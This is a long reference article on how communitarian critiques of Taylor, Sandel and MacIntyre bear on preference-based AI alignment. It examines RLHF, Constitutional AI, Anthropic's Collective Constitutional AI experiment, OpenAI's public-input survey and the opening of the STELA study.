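# Public and community-specific AI alignment as an answer to the communitarian objection

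## The communitarian objection and what an answer would need

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act according to the values of one or more people. Most developers learn those values from preferences, by asking many people individually which of two answers is better. Public and community-specific alignment is a group of projects whose makers look to a public or a particular community for those values instead. Some have invited citizens to draft principles for a chatbot, some have interviewed people about what guides them in hard choices, and some have trained a model on the norms or texts of a single community.

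These projects bear on an older dispute in political philosophy about communitarianism, the view that communities constitute persons and their values, so political and moral theory cannot start from unattached individuals. If that is right, a method that collects separate individual preferences will miss much of what people value, even if it surveys more people.

### Preference-based alignment

A newly built language model only predicts how a text continues, and doing that well does not make it helpful or safe. Preference-based alignment trains the model further to satisfy the preferences that people state or show. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators, usually hired for the task, read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to score any answer,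 so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

Fitting scores to choices takes an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual one: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected value to that person. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), this comes to

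$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point for A predicts that about 73 choices in 100 will go to A.

The formula describes one chooser, but the developer pools comparisons from many. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators prefer a frank answer to a question about a dying parent and 30 prefer a reticent one. The best fit scores the frank answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85 points, and the trained model will lean towards frankness with everyone. If the 30 all came from one religious community and had a reason for their choice, the scores would not reflect either fact. This pooling is a form of aggregation, meaning any rule that turns many individual inputs into one collective result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that in RLHF it amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for its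 place in each voter's ranking. The annotators are therefore in effect voting, though they may well not know it.

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces most of these comparisons with a constitution, a written list of principles for judging a model's answers during training. The model drafts an answer, criticises it in the light of a principle and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model further on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model replaces the human annotator in choosing which of two answers better fits a principle, and a reward model learns from those choices in the usual way. Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used the principles for harmlessness. For harmlessness, people therefore contribute a short text instead of many thousands of choices, so it matters a great deal who writes that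 text. Anthropic's own researchers wrote the original version.

### The communitarian case

Modern communitarianism began as a reaction to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own position in it or their own convictions. His main critics, Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer, objected that people judge what is just using the language and traditions of a particular society, so a theory that sets these aside leaves them little to reason with. The label "communitarian" came mostly from other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*, MacIntyre denied ever having been one, Taylor and Walzer identify as liberals, and Sandel prefers "republican".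 Moore, in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"*, argues that these thinkers oppose atomism and not necessarily liberalism.

Taylor (1985), in *Atomism*, uses the term for the view that individuals are self-sufficient and society is a means to their separate ends. He traces this view to seventeenth-century social contract theories and also finds it in some forms of utilitarianism, though he admits that hardly anyone but its opponents uses the word. He argues against libertarians such as Robert Nozick, who give individuals rights that do not depend on any duty to a society. Taylor argues that if these rights rest on a human capacity, such as the capacity to direct one's own life, then that capacity must be worth developing in oneself and in others. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society, where other people raise them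 and maintain the necessary institutions. Anyone who asserts the rights therefore has a duty to support those institutions.

In another essay, "Irreducibly Social Goods", Taylor turns from persons to the things they value. *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos* (Helfer and Camati, 2019) explains the essay's central distinction between convergent and shared goods. A convergent good, such as a flood barrier, may serve many people at once, but its value is the sum of its benefits to each of them. A shared good, such as a language or a form of worship, exists only because people hold it in common, and it cannot be divided into individual benefits.

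In a choir, for example, each singer gets private benefits, such as company or an evening out of the house, that they could get elsewhere. Singing together is not a private benefit, because no singer has it alone. Hoipkemier (2018), who also uses ensemble music as an example, describes Taylor's point as the difference between what is good "for us" and what is good for me and for you.

Atomists can object that only individuals think, sing or enjoy anything, and that talk of something more implies a mysterious collective mind. Taylor accepts that individuals do the thinking, but he argues that they cannot do it from scratch, because thoughts need a language and a language is the practice of a community. In an example that Helfer and Camati retell, a Neolithic village could not build a pyramid because it lacked the labour. It also could not call anyone "sophisticated", but more labour would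 not have helped with that, because the village lacked the background that gives the word its meaning. Taylor applies the same reasoning to cultures. If the virtues and experiences that cultures make possible are worth cultivating, he argues, people should foster the cultures "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves" (quoted in Rothfork, *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7*).

Sandel argues that people who think of themselves as bound only by ties they have chosen cannot make sense of obligations that they commonly recognise and even prize. *Communitarianism*, an article on the LittleSis website, lists his examples as solidarity, loyalty, historic memory and religious faith. A woman who fasts because her family and congregation fast did not choose the fast from a set of options, so a dataset that records it as one of her tastes, like her taste in films, misrepresents what it means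 to her.

In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre starts from practices, which are cooperative activities, such as chess, farming or architecture, that have their own goods and standards of excellence. He imagines a child who learns chess for sweets. As long as the child wants only sweets, cheating works as well as playing fairly. The child can discover what else the game offers only by submitting to its standards, and cannot judge those other goods until then. Practices belong to traditions. By a tradition, MacIntyre means an argument carried on over generations about the goods of a way of life, with its own texts, authorities and standards of correction.

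The communitarian programme has weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that MacIntyre's picture of a close local community, whose members accept their roles without much reflection, fits large, quarrelsome industrial societies poorly. Few readers liked Walzer's suggestion that the Indian caste system might be just by its own standards. Liberals raise the same worry on behalf of members who dissent.

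### Three claims that need separating

The term "communitarian" tends to cover three claims: that people form their values in communities, that some goods exist only when people share them, and that a tradition has its own standards for who judges well. The designer of an alignment method would have to do very different things to satisfy each one.

Few people dispute that values form in communities, but developers can still learn about those values by asking people individually. A linguist can record a language by interviewing individual speakers, although none of them invented it. Similarly, an annotator who grew up Methodist brings that upbringing to the task. Developers therefore need to sample carefully, because annotators hired in one place bring the upbringing common there. Developers should also treat the answers with some caution, since people adapt what they want to what their circumstances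 allow.

Shared goods are harder to account for. Suppose the people of a small town speak a minority language at home and English at work. When they rate an assistant's answers, each resident prefers the English ones because they read more fluently, so training on the pooled ratings teaches the assistant to answer in English. Each rating is accurate, but the minority language is used less, which none of the residents wanted. An economist would call this a coordination failure and instead ask residents which language the assistant should use with everyone. That would probably save the language in this case, but it still treats the language as something each resident values by some amount, and adds up those amounts. On Taylor's view, the language belongs to the residents together and can't be divided into individual shares. A resident can report what the language means to the town, but a method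 that counts this report as a private preference misinterprets evidence about the community.

The claim about standards conflicts directly with equal weighting. A chess club relies on its stronger players, not its beginners, to judge whether a sacrifice was brilliant. A tradition of religious law ranks its interpreters by learning, and a member who picks the worse of two rulings has made an error that more learned members can point out. Developers can give some annotators more weight, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss selecting the people whom a harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know most about it. But this gives people weight for their exposure to harm, as the developer defines it, whereas MacIntyre's competent judges earn their standing within the practice.

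### Norms for a social role

Within alignment research, the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues comes closest to the communitarian complaint. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and break it into four theses: people act, roughly, to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; rational agency consists in maximising expected utility; aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences; and aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

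Their main objection is that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value but a poor replacement for it. Most alignment methods also assume that preferences are "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of the norms around them. Sometimes society's influence is superficial, as when a person follows a norm because it is convenient. In other cases it is constitutive, so that nobody could remove a parent's concern for a child, or a feminist's wish to uphold a norm of equality, and find a "real" private preference underneath.

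The formal case for aggregation rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Assume that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system must prefer whatever everyone prefers. Then the system's utility for an outcome x has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

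Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the proof's assumptions rather than its logic, especially the assumptions that each person's values fit on one scale and that these scales can be compared between people. From Taylor's perspective, the equation is atomist because every term belongs to one individual. The choir can appear in it only as something each singer individually wants.

Annotators' choices are the wrong data for adding up people's welfare. An annotator asked "which reply is more harmful?" applies a standard of harmfulness and does not report her own welfare. On this reading, RLHF already teaches models the norms of a role, though it is misleadingly described as aggregating preferences. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, for example, weighting all annotators equally trains the model to miss them too.

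Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the normative standards appropriate to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, who does not presume to know what a person wants, admits that some options cannot be compared, and will not harm third parties on request. Two methods they see as steps in this direction are Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public supply the principles, and moral graph elicitation, in which people describe their values in an interview and compare them.

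The diagnosis by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is largely communitarian, since it holds that values come before preferences and are social throughout. Their remedy, as they say, is contractualist. Standards get their authority from a fair agreement among parties who keep their different values, and the scheme should work even if most of those parties are self-interested. Where no agreement exists, designers may fall back on norms that people would hypothetically accept. Taylor found the roots of atomism in this family of theories. His charge applies less to the versions by Rawls and by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem to favour, because these require people to justify principles to one another and not merely to profit from them. Still, the authority rests with agreement and not with a community's inherited norms, many of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard as oppressive.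 The role of AI assistant also lacks a tradition, since it is a recent commercial invention with no generations of argument behind it about what excellence in the role would be. They do add that AI systems can follow standards "we" endorse only if there is a "we", a condition any communitarian would stress.

### Fair procedure

Four years earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) had shifted the question from which values are true to how to choose values fairly. Reasonable people hold conflicting moral beliefs. Even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who remained unpersuaded. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that free and equal people could endorse while keeping their own convictions, and examines three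 ways of finding them.

One approach Gabriel considers is an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. His leading candidate is human rights, which African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have each justified in their own way. A communitarian can accept this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Taylor also proposed that people agree on human rights norms and live with disagreement about why they are right. But such agreement is thin, since people can jointly condemn cruel punishment and then disagree about whether amputation for theft is cruel. Gabriel sees a similar problem in AI ethics, where a review of 84 documents found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial divergence over what they mean. He also considers aligning AI with the principles of justice of the society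 it operates in, which would be closer to Walzer's view. He thinks this works only up to a point, since a society may support oppressive practices, societies clash, and advanced AI may be hard to divide along borders.

Gabriel's next procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles for AI without knowing who they are or what they believe. This is the device that provoked the communitarian objection. A believer behind the veil no longer has the tradition she would have judged by. The last procedure is social choice theory, which combines individual views by a fair rule. Gabriel is unenthusiastic about it, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and because Kenneth Arrow and his successors proved that any rule for ranking outcomes from individual orderings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. In all three procedures, fairness means fairness between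 individuals. A tradition that ranks its own judges is heard as one reasonable outlook among several, but its ranking carries no weight with anyone outside it.

### The argument in 2026

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how alignment researchers treat values. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four founding works of the field, kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern, and annotated them by hand. Most of these papers do not define values and use preferences as a proxy, which risks reducing culturally situated concepts to binary choices. The founding works include the main early papers on RLHF, so the sample was likely to lean towards preferences, but this does less to explain the missing definitions. Smart and colleagues also see researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with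 language models as judges, which could close off other ways of contesting the values in a model. Replacing annotators also removes the individual people that even an atomist approach starts from.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, applies the objection to a hospital. Nurses may learn to put holistic care and patient advocacy first, while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, though both accept the same bioethical principles, such as autonomy and justice. Pooling the two professions' preferences erases this difference, which an AI system on the ward has to work with. Nursing and medicine here are practices much as MacIntyre describes them. Li nevertheless follows Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in proposing to find the cooperative norms that fit each setting. She also warns that methods that rely on communities to deliberate and state their values place the work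 on those communities, and that the ones with the weakest institutions for it may fare worst.

### Four questions for every case

The projects differ in almost every way, from the number of people involved to what the trained model does. This reference compares them using the same four questions, which are its own. None of the authors above poses them as a set.

1. Who gives the input: a person alone, a group in discussion, or a body that speaks for a tradition? In RLHF it is a person alone, who can report on a shared good but cannot work out with the others what it asks of them.

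2. In what form do they give it? A choice between two answers carries no reasons. Nor does it show whether the person thinks the wish behind it worthy or base, a distinction that Taylor calls strong evaluation. A written principle, an account of a hard decision or a legal text can carry more.

3. Whose judgement counts for more, and by whose standard? RLHF normally counts annotators' choices equally, after the developer has decided who may annotate and under what instructions. A tradition would want its own standard to settle who judges well.

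4. Who can revise the result? Members of a tradition go on arguing, and they correct earlier answers by standards they share. With RLHF and the original Constitutional AI, only the developer can reopen the matter, by training the model again.

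## Collective Constitutional AI: rules voted on by a sample of Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, asked about a thousand Americans to write a list of principles for Constitutional AI. They trained one language model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own, and compared the two. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), who report the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*, believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned (trained further to change its behaviour) on principles collected from the public.

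### Choosing a public

The researchers first had to decide which public to ask. *Collective Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic blog post that came out before the paper, lists the options they considered, including recruiting outwards from affinity groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They chose a representative sample of US adults instead, as a manageable first step. This choice matters to a communitarian because a representative sample selects people as individuals, regardless of the communities they belong to. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers could not match it on race because they depended on the recruiting survey company's demographic tools.

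Huang and colleagues also screened people for familiarity with generative AI. Participants had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had drawn a lot of spam and off-topic text. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than having recently read about and discussed generative AI, so the 1,002 participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

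### Writing and voting on rules

The participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote on one another's statements. They read that a team of AI researchers wanted help picking rules for a chatbot, then voted on proposed rules one at a time, choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". After casting 30 votes, they could propose their own rule.

The researchers supplied 21 seed statements because participants in the pilots had been unsure what to write. Seven came from principles in Anthropic's constitution. The researchers wrote the rest to cover a range of views, including some they expected to be contentious, such as a rule that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

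The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, which is roughly the number of votes per submitted statement.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements by itself, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant statements, and reworded others to keep them. This left 275, about a quarter of the original number. It removed some statements for technical reasons. For example, it cut a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, because a list of principles cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything. Other decisions were less clear-cut, such as removing a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions. Participants cast an average of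 about 38 votes each, so most never saw most of the 275 statements.

### Group-aware consensus

Polis also groups participants who vote alike. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many votes to the few dimensions on which people differ most. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups, in this case two, which Huang and colleagues put at 708 and 386 people. The total of 1,094 is 92 more than their stated sample of 1,002. They do not explain the difference, but it is probably because the groups include participants who were later removed as invalid. Anthropic notes that its own version of the figure uses data from before that removal.

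To choose among the statements, the researchers used group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies together the estimated rates of agreement in each opinion group:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *s* is a statement, *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "Agree" on *s*. The score runs from 0 to 1. Only "Agree" votes raise it, so a participant who passes lowers the score as much as one who disagrees.

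The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length, and they wanted the two models to be comparable. These are sensible engineering reasons, but the cutoff therefore does not reflect any view about how much agreement a public rule should have. The median score was 0.70, so a statement of about average popularity just missed the cutoff.

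If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a rule, its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and it passes. If 95% of the larger group but only 60% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and the rule fails, even though about 83% of all participants support it, based on the group sizes that Huang and colleagues give. Even if everyone in the larger group agrees, a rule needs the support of 72.3% of the smaller group to pass. About 107 people in the smaller group, or one in ten of all participants, could therefore block a rule that everyone else wanted.

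A rule's score also depends on the number of groups. A rule with 90% agreement in each of two groups scores 0.81 and passes easily, but with 90% agreement in each of four groups it would score 0.656 and fail, although its overall support is the same. In this experiment the cutoff would probably have dropped too, because the researchers took the 95 highest-scoring ideas, but the problem would affect anyone who reused 0.723 as a fixed standard.

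### From statements to a constitution

The researchers next turned the surviving statements into 75 principles to use as training instructions. Three of them independently merged overlapping statements and settled their differences by consensus. They then reworded each result to fit a template, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Merging duplicate statements removed some information about what mattered to participants. If ten people independently write that the AI should tell the truth, that suggests it matters to them, but the merged list doesn't show how many people wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure it made the right choice. The researchers also gave every principle the same weight, although they thought some were probably more important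 to people than others.

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behavior, whereas Anthropic's focus more on what to avoid. Anthropic borrowed from published sources, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public mostly seems to have used its own words, apart from one principle that closely follows Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics.

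Some of the public's principles are very vague. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes instructions to choose the response that has "the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would vote against these, which helps explain why they were adopted. But they leave the definition of a good response to the model that judges the responses.

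### How the models compared

Both models date from 2023 and are the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time, so the results below describe models several generations old. The two had the same training data, settings and random seeds, and differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
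| GSM8K, school mathematics problems (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score rates a model by how often people preferred its answers to another model's, with the released version of Claude Instant set at zero. The two models were practically equal in knowledge, mathematics and helpfulness. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Their table labels this row "Harmfulness", but the text treats it as harmlessness. The earlier blog post reported no significant difference.

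The most favourable result for the public's constitution came from BBQ, a test of social bias that checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when the information provided does not settle the question. The model with the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested, with the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the improvement on disability. That is plausible, but none of the 75 principles mentions physical appearance, where the model also improved a lot. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small. The researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much these scores would change if they repeated the training.

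Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to opinion poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. The model with the public's constitution was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, even though Americans wrote its rules. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, which people answering a poll seldom do.

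If they are right, the participants may have got what they asked for. They voted on how a chatbot should behave, and many wanted it to be impartial, which is close to the role-based norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. This also means a model can follow a community's rules without sharing its members' opinions, so a test of opinions is a poor test of whether the rules worked.

In sample conversations, the models sometimes differed in ways that fit their constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other said it had no view. The public's constitution also has a principle favouring the "least scary" response, and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story, but the other model told one.

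### What happened to the common good

Two of the seed statements were about the dispute between communitarians and their opponents. One would have the AI put "the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other would have it put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Both are cruder than the positions Taylor and Nozick defended, but they conflict. Huang and colleagues report dropping both for lack of consensus across the opinion groups.

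One principle about the common good did remain, calling for the response that most encourages the common good, inspires peaceful dialogue and "helps communities flourish together". Unlike the two seed statements, it does not specify what should give way when a community's interests conflict with an individual's, so a libertarian could agree with it as easily as a communitarian. Selecting statements by agreement between groups who vote differently will tend to keep ones like this and remove those that take a side.

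The same seems to have happened with other subjects. The researchers tagged eight of their seed statements as potentially controversial. Seven of these, including the ones on free speech, historical injustice, marginalised communities and support for democracy, have no close counterpart among the 75 principles. The exception is a statement against endorsing conspiracy theories.

To assess how far the public agreed, Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of "Agree" and "Disagree" votes, so that an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would score if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. They conclude that public participation in AI could perhaps transcend partisan divides. Participants did agree about a lot, but many of the statements were like "The AI should be kind", which doesn't divide people along partisan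 lines. They still disagreed in familiar ways on the few statements that made them choose between goods.

Conflicts that the constitution doesn't address can still come up in conversations. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay and help run the family shop. The public's constitution has principles about human autonomy, being as helpful to the user as possible, and flourishing communities, but it does not rank them. Huang and colleagues admit that they left such trade-offs to the model, and say that future work will need more human input on them. My guess is that the model usually favors the user's own wishes, since the user is the only person in the conversation.

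The agreement is thin in the same way as Gabriel's overlapping consensus, and the scoring rule made it thinner by removing statements the groups were known to disagree on.

It is less clear what happened to the seed statement that the AI should be "respectful of non-Western perspectives". None of the 75 principles mentions such perspectives, but Huang and colleagues do not include the statement in their examples of dropped ones. It may have scored too low, or someone may have merged it into a broader principle about accepting people of all races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. Anthropic's constitution, written by a few of its employees, has four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, while the constitution based on a vote among Americans has none specifically about them. Huang and colleagues do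 warn that their constitution is unlikely to reflect what other publics want.

### Is this majority rule?

An obvious criticism is that the method replaces the developer's values with those of the majority. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, sees a growing tension between majoritarian governance of AI and more pluralistic approaches, which align models with the values of individual users or small groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* answers the criticism by explaining that group-aware consensus identifies the opinion groups first, so 51% of people cannot simply overrule the other 49%.

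This reply is correct for large groups. If a bare majority forms one opinion group and everyone who disagrees forms the other, a rule that only the majority likes scores close to zero. Even if the two sides are spread evenly across both groups, the score is only about 0.26.

Small communities get much less protection. For example, a religious community might make up 5% of the participants, or about 55 people, and unanimously reject a rule that everyone else supports. If its members are all in the smaller opinion group, agreement there falls to about 86%, and the rule still passes with a score of 0.86. If they are all in the larger group, it passes with 0.92. Polis would give the community its own group only if its votes stood out enough. Because Polis forms groups from votes on rules for chatbots, two people in the same group may have nothing else in common.

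A large enough opinion group can block a rule, but it needs the other group's support to get one adopted. The power to block rules helps a community that wants to be left alone. It helps less for the town in the previous section that needs the assistant to use its minority language, because a rule about that language would need wide support from people who don't speak it.

One could answer that rules for a chatbot used by everyone should have general support, and that a community with particular needs should have its own model. The Collective Intelligence Project seems to agree, at least in part. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, it hopes that communities around the world will use such techniques to train models suited to their own culture and context. Its later Community Models framework is meant to let any group do this with an open-source model. Members propose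 principles on Polis and vote on each other's, and the same score is used to choose among them.

That would solve the problem of outsiders voting on the community's rules, but the framework would still count every member's vote equally. Huang and colleagues regard equal votes as part of what makes their process fair, and it is hard to think of a better rule for strangers. However, equal votes fit badly with MacIntyre's kind of tradition. If a congregation used the framework to write rules for answering questions about religious law, its most learned member and its newest one would have the same say.

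### Voting without discussion

Participants can mention a shared good, such as a flourishing community, when they write a rule, which they couldn't do if they were only comparing two replies about tax forms. But the other participants can only agree, disagree or pass, so their votes don't show their reasons. Someone who votes against putting the common good first may fear an overbearing state, or may think a chatbot shouldn't deal with such questions.

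Anthropic calls the exercise "online deliberation", but participants could not discuss the proposals they saw or ask people why they had made them. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that deliberation might have produced a more reflective public voice. The communitarian objection goes beyond how carefully people voted, because each of the thousand participants had to work out alone what any shared good required of them. The later STELA study used group discussion instead, and the moral graph study reran the Anthropic process to compare it with its own interviews.

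Discussion might also have shown how much of the agreement was only about wording. Huang and colleagues note that people can accept the same general principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that examples of a model's behaviour would have helped participants connect principles to their application. Two people may both want balanced information that reflects all sides, but disagree about whether creationism is one of the sides in a biology lesson.

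### Do the models follow the principles?

Public input matters only if it changes what the model does. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the models followed their constitutions, so they gave example conversations. Two of the researchers wrote prompts that they hoped would bring out differences between the models, so the examples are not a representative sample.

Some of the favourable responses are also less convincing in full. The public's constitution has a principle against providing information without high confidence that it is valid. When the researchers asked the model whether it accepted this, its answer began with agreement that accuracy should be a high priority, and they count this as a favourable response. The rest of the answer, which appears in an appendix, comes close to the opposite position, that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence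 could limit transparency.

In another example, the researchers asked whether the model trained on the public constitution could learn new things. It replied that it was designed to "continuously learn and improve", which fits a public principle favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". The model trained on Anthropic's constitution said, more accurately, that it did not change with new experiences. The public had also asked for truthfulness, so the public model seems to have followed one of its principles over another.

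In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at individual principles more systematically. They gathered 185 principles from AI research and psychology and had a language model use each one to pick the better answer in pairs that people had already compared. Positively worded principles, such as one that favours the most reliable answer, matched people's choices better than negatively worded ones. But when they fine-tuned models on a constitution, the models followed its negatively worded principles well and struggled with the positively worded ones.

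This matters for the public's constitution because most of it is positively worded, so the participants may have preferred the type of rule that is harder to train into a model. The evidence is indirect, since Kyrychenko and colleagues did not test Anthropic's two models and concentrated on safety, but it suggests that including a principle in a constitution does not guarantee that the model learns it.

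They also used a statistical method to reduce a constitution of 58 principles to 15, and found that a model trained on the shorter one still performed strongly on safety tests and kept its ability in reasoning and mathematics. If three quarters of a constitution can be removed with so little effect, many of its principles must overlap or do very little. A community that got one of its own principles into a list of 75 might not notice any difference in the model.

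### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025

Anthropic's participants had no formal part in the process after the vote. The researchers merged and reworded the statements, and the finished models were compared by paid raters who were recruited separately. The participants could not object to a merged principle or ask for a second round.

OpenAI has since tried a different approach. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. The company had already been running pilot studies with a similar number of people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Survey participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. For each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, they ranked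 four possible answers and explained their ranking, but they did not read the Model Spec or vote on it.

OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how closely the written rules match public opinion.

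Researchers and a language model drafted changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. It focused on preferences shared across the whole group and left disagreements between participants for future research, though it says it could one day offer several sets of defaults for different value systems.

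The two companies gave the public different kinds of influence. Anthropic's participants could write rules, and after moderation their votes largely determined which ones stayed, but Anthropic used the resulting constitution in an experimental model. OpenAI's participants could give reasons, which Polis did not allow, and their answers contributed to changes in the Model Spec, which the company uses, though they could not vote on those changes. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment as a way of getting public feedback.

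When Anthropic published its experiment, its main chatbot, Claude, relied on a constitution that Anthropic employees had curated. Caputo writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully incorporated the results of public deliberation into its models. But he wrote most of his essay in 2024, before OpenAI's survey, and his evidence about Anthropic is a newspaper report from October 2023. His claim is therefore better evidence about the first experiments than about what either company does now.

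## The STELA study: rules drawn from discussion within community groups

Anthropic's participants voted on rules without discussing them. Around the same time, researchers at Google DeepMind drew rules from group discussions. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held video sessions with small groups of Americans between December 2022 and March 2023 and turned their comments on a chatbot's answers into 38 rules. Gabriel, whose work on fair procedures appears in the first section, is a co-author. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, so the study covers how to get rules from people, not how a chatbot behaves after training on them.

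### How the sessions worked

The researchers chose four groups: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. They wanted groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States, because developers seldom consult the people whom a harmful system affects most. They also needed groups they could recruit easily. An outside company found 44 participants (12 women, 9 Latina/o/x, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian) who varied in age, income and where they lived. Each group had two 90-minute sessions, each with a different set of four to six people.

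The participants discussed sample conversations between a user and a chatbot. Four experts, with backgrounds such as journalism and civil rights law, first listed common themes of abusive speech against each group. The researchers then had a language model generate hundreds of conversations on these themes, and picked 6 to 10 for each session. They looked for borderline answers, since obviously harmless or toxic ones would leave little to discuss. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, then says that five years in industry mean the user is no longer "underprivileged".

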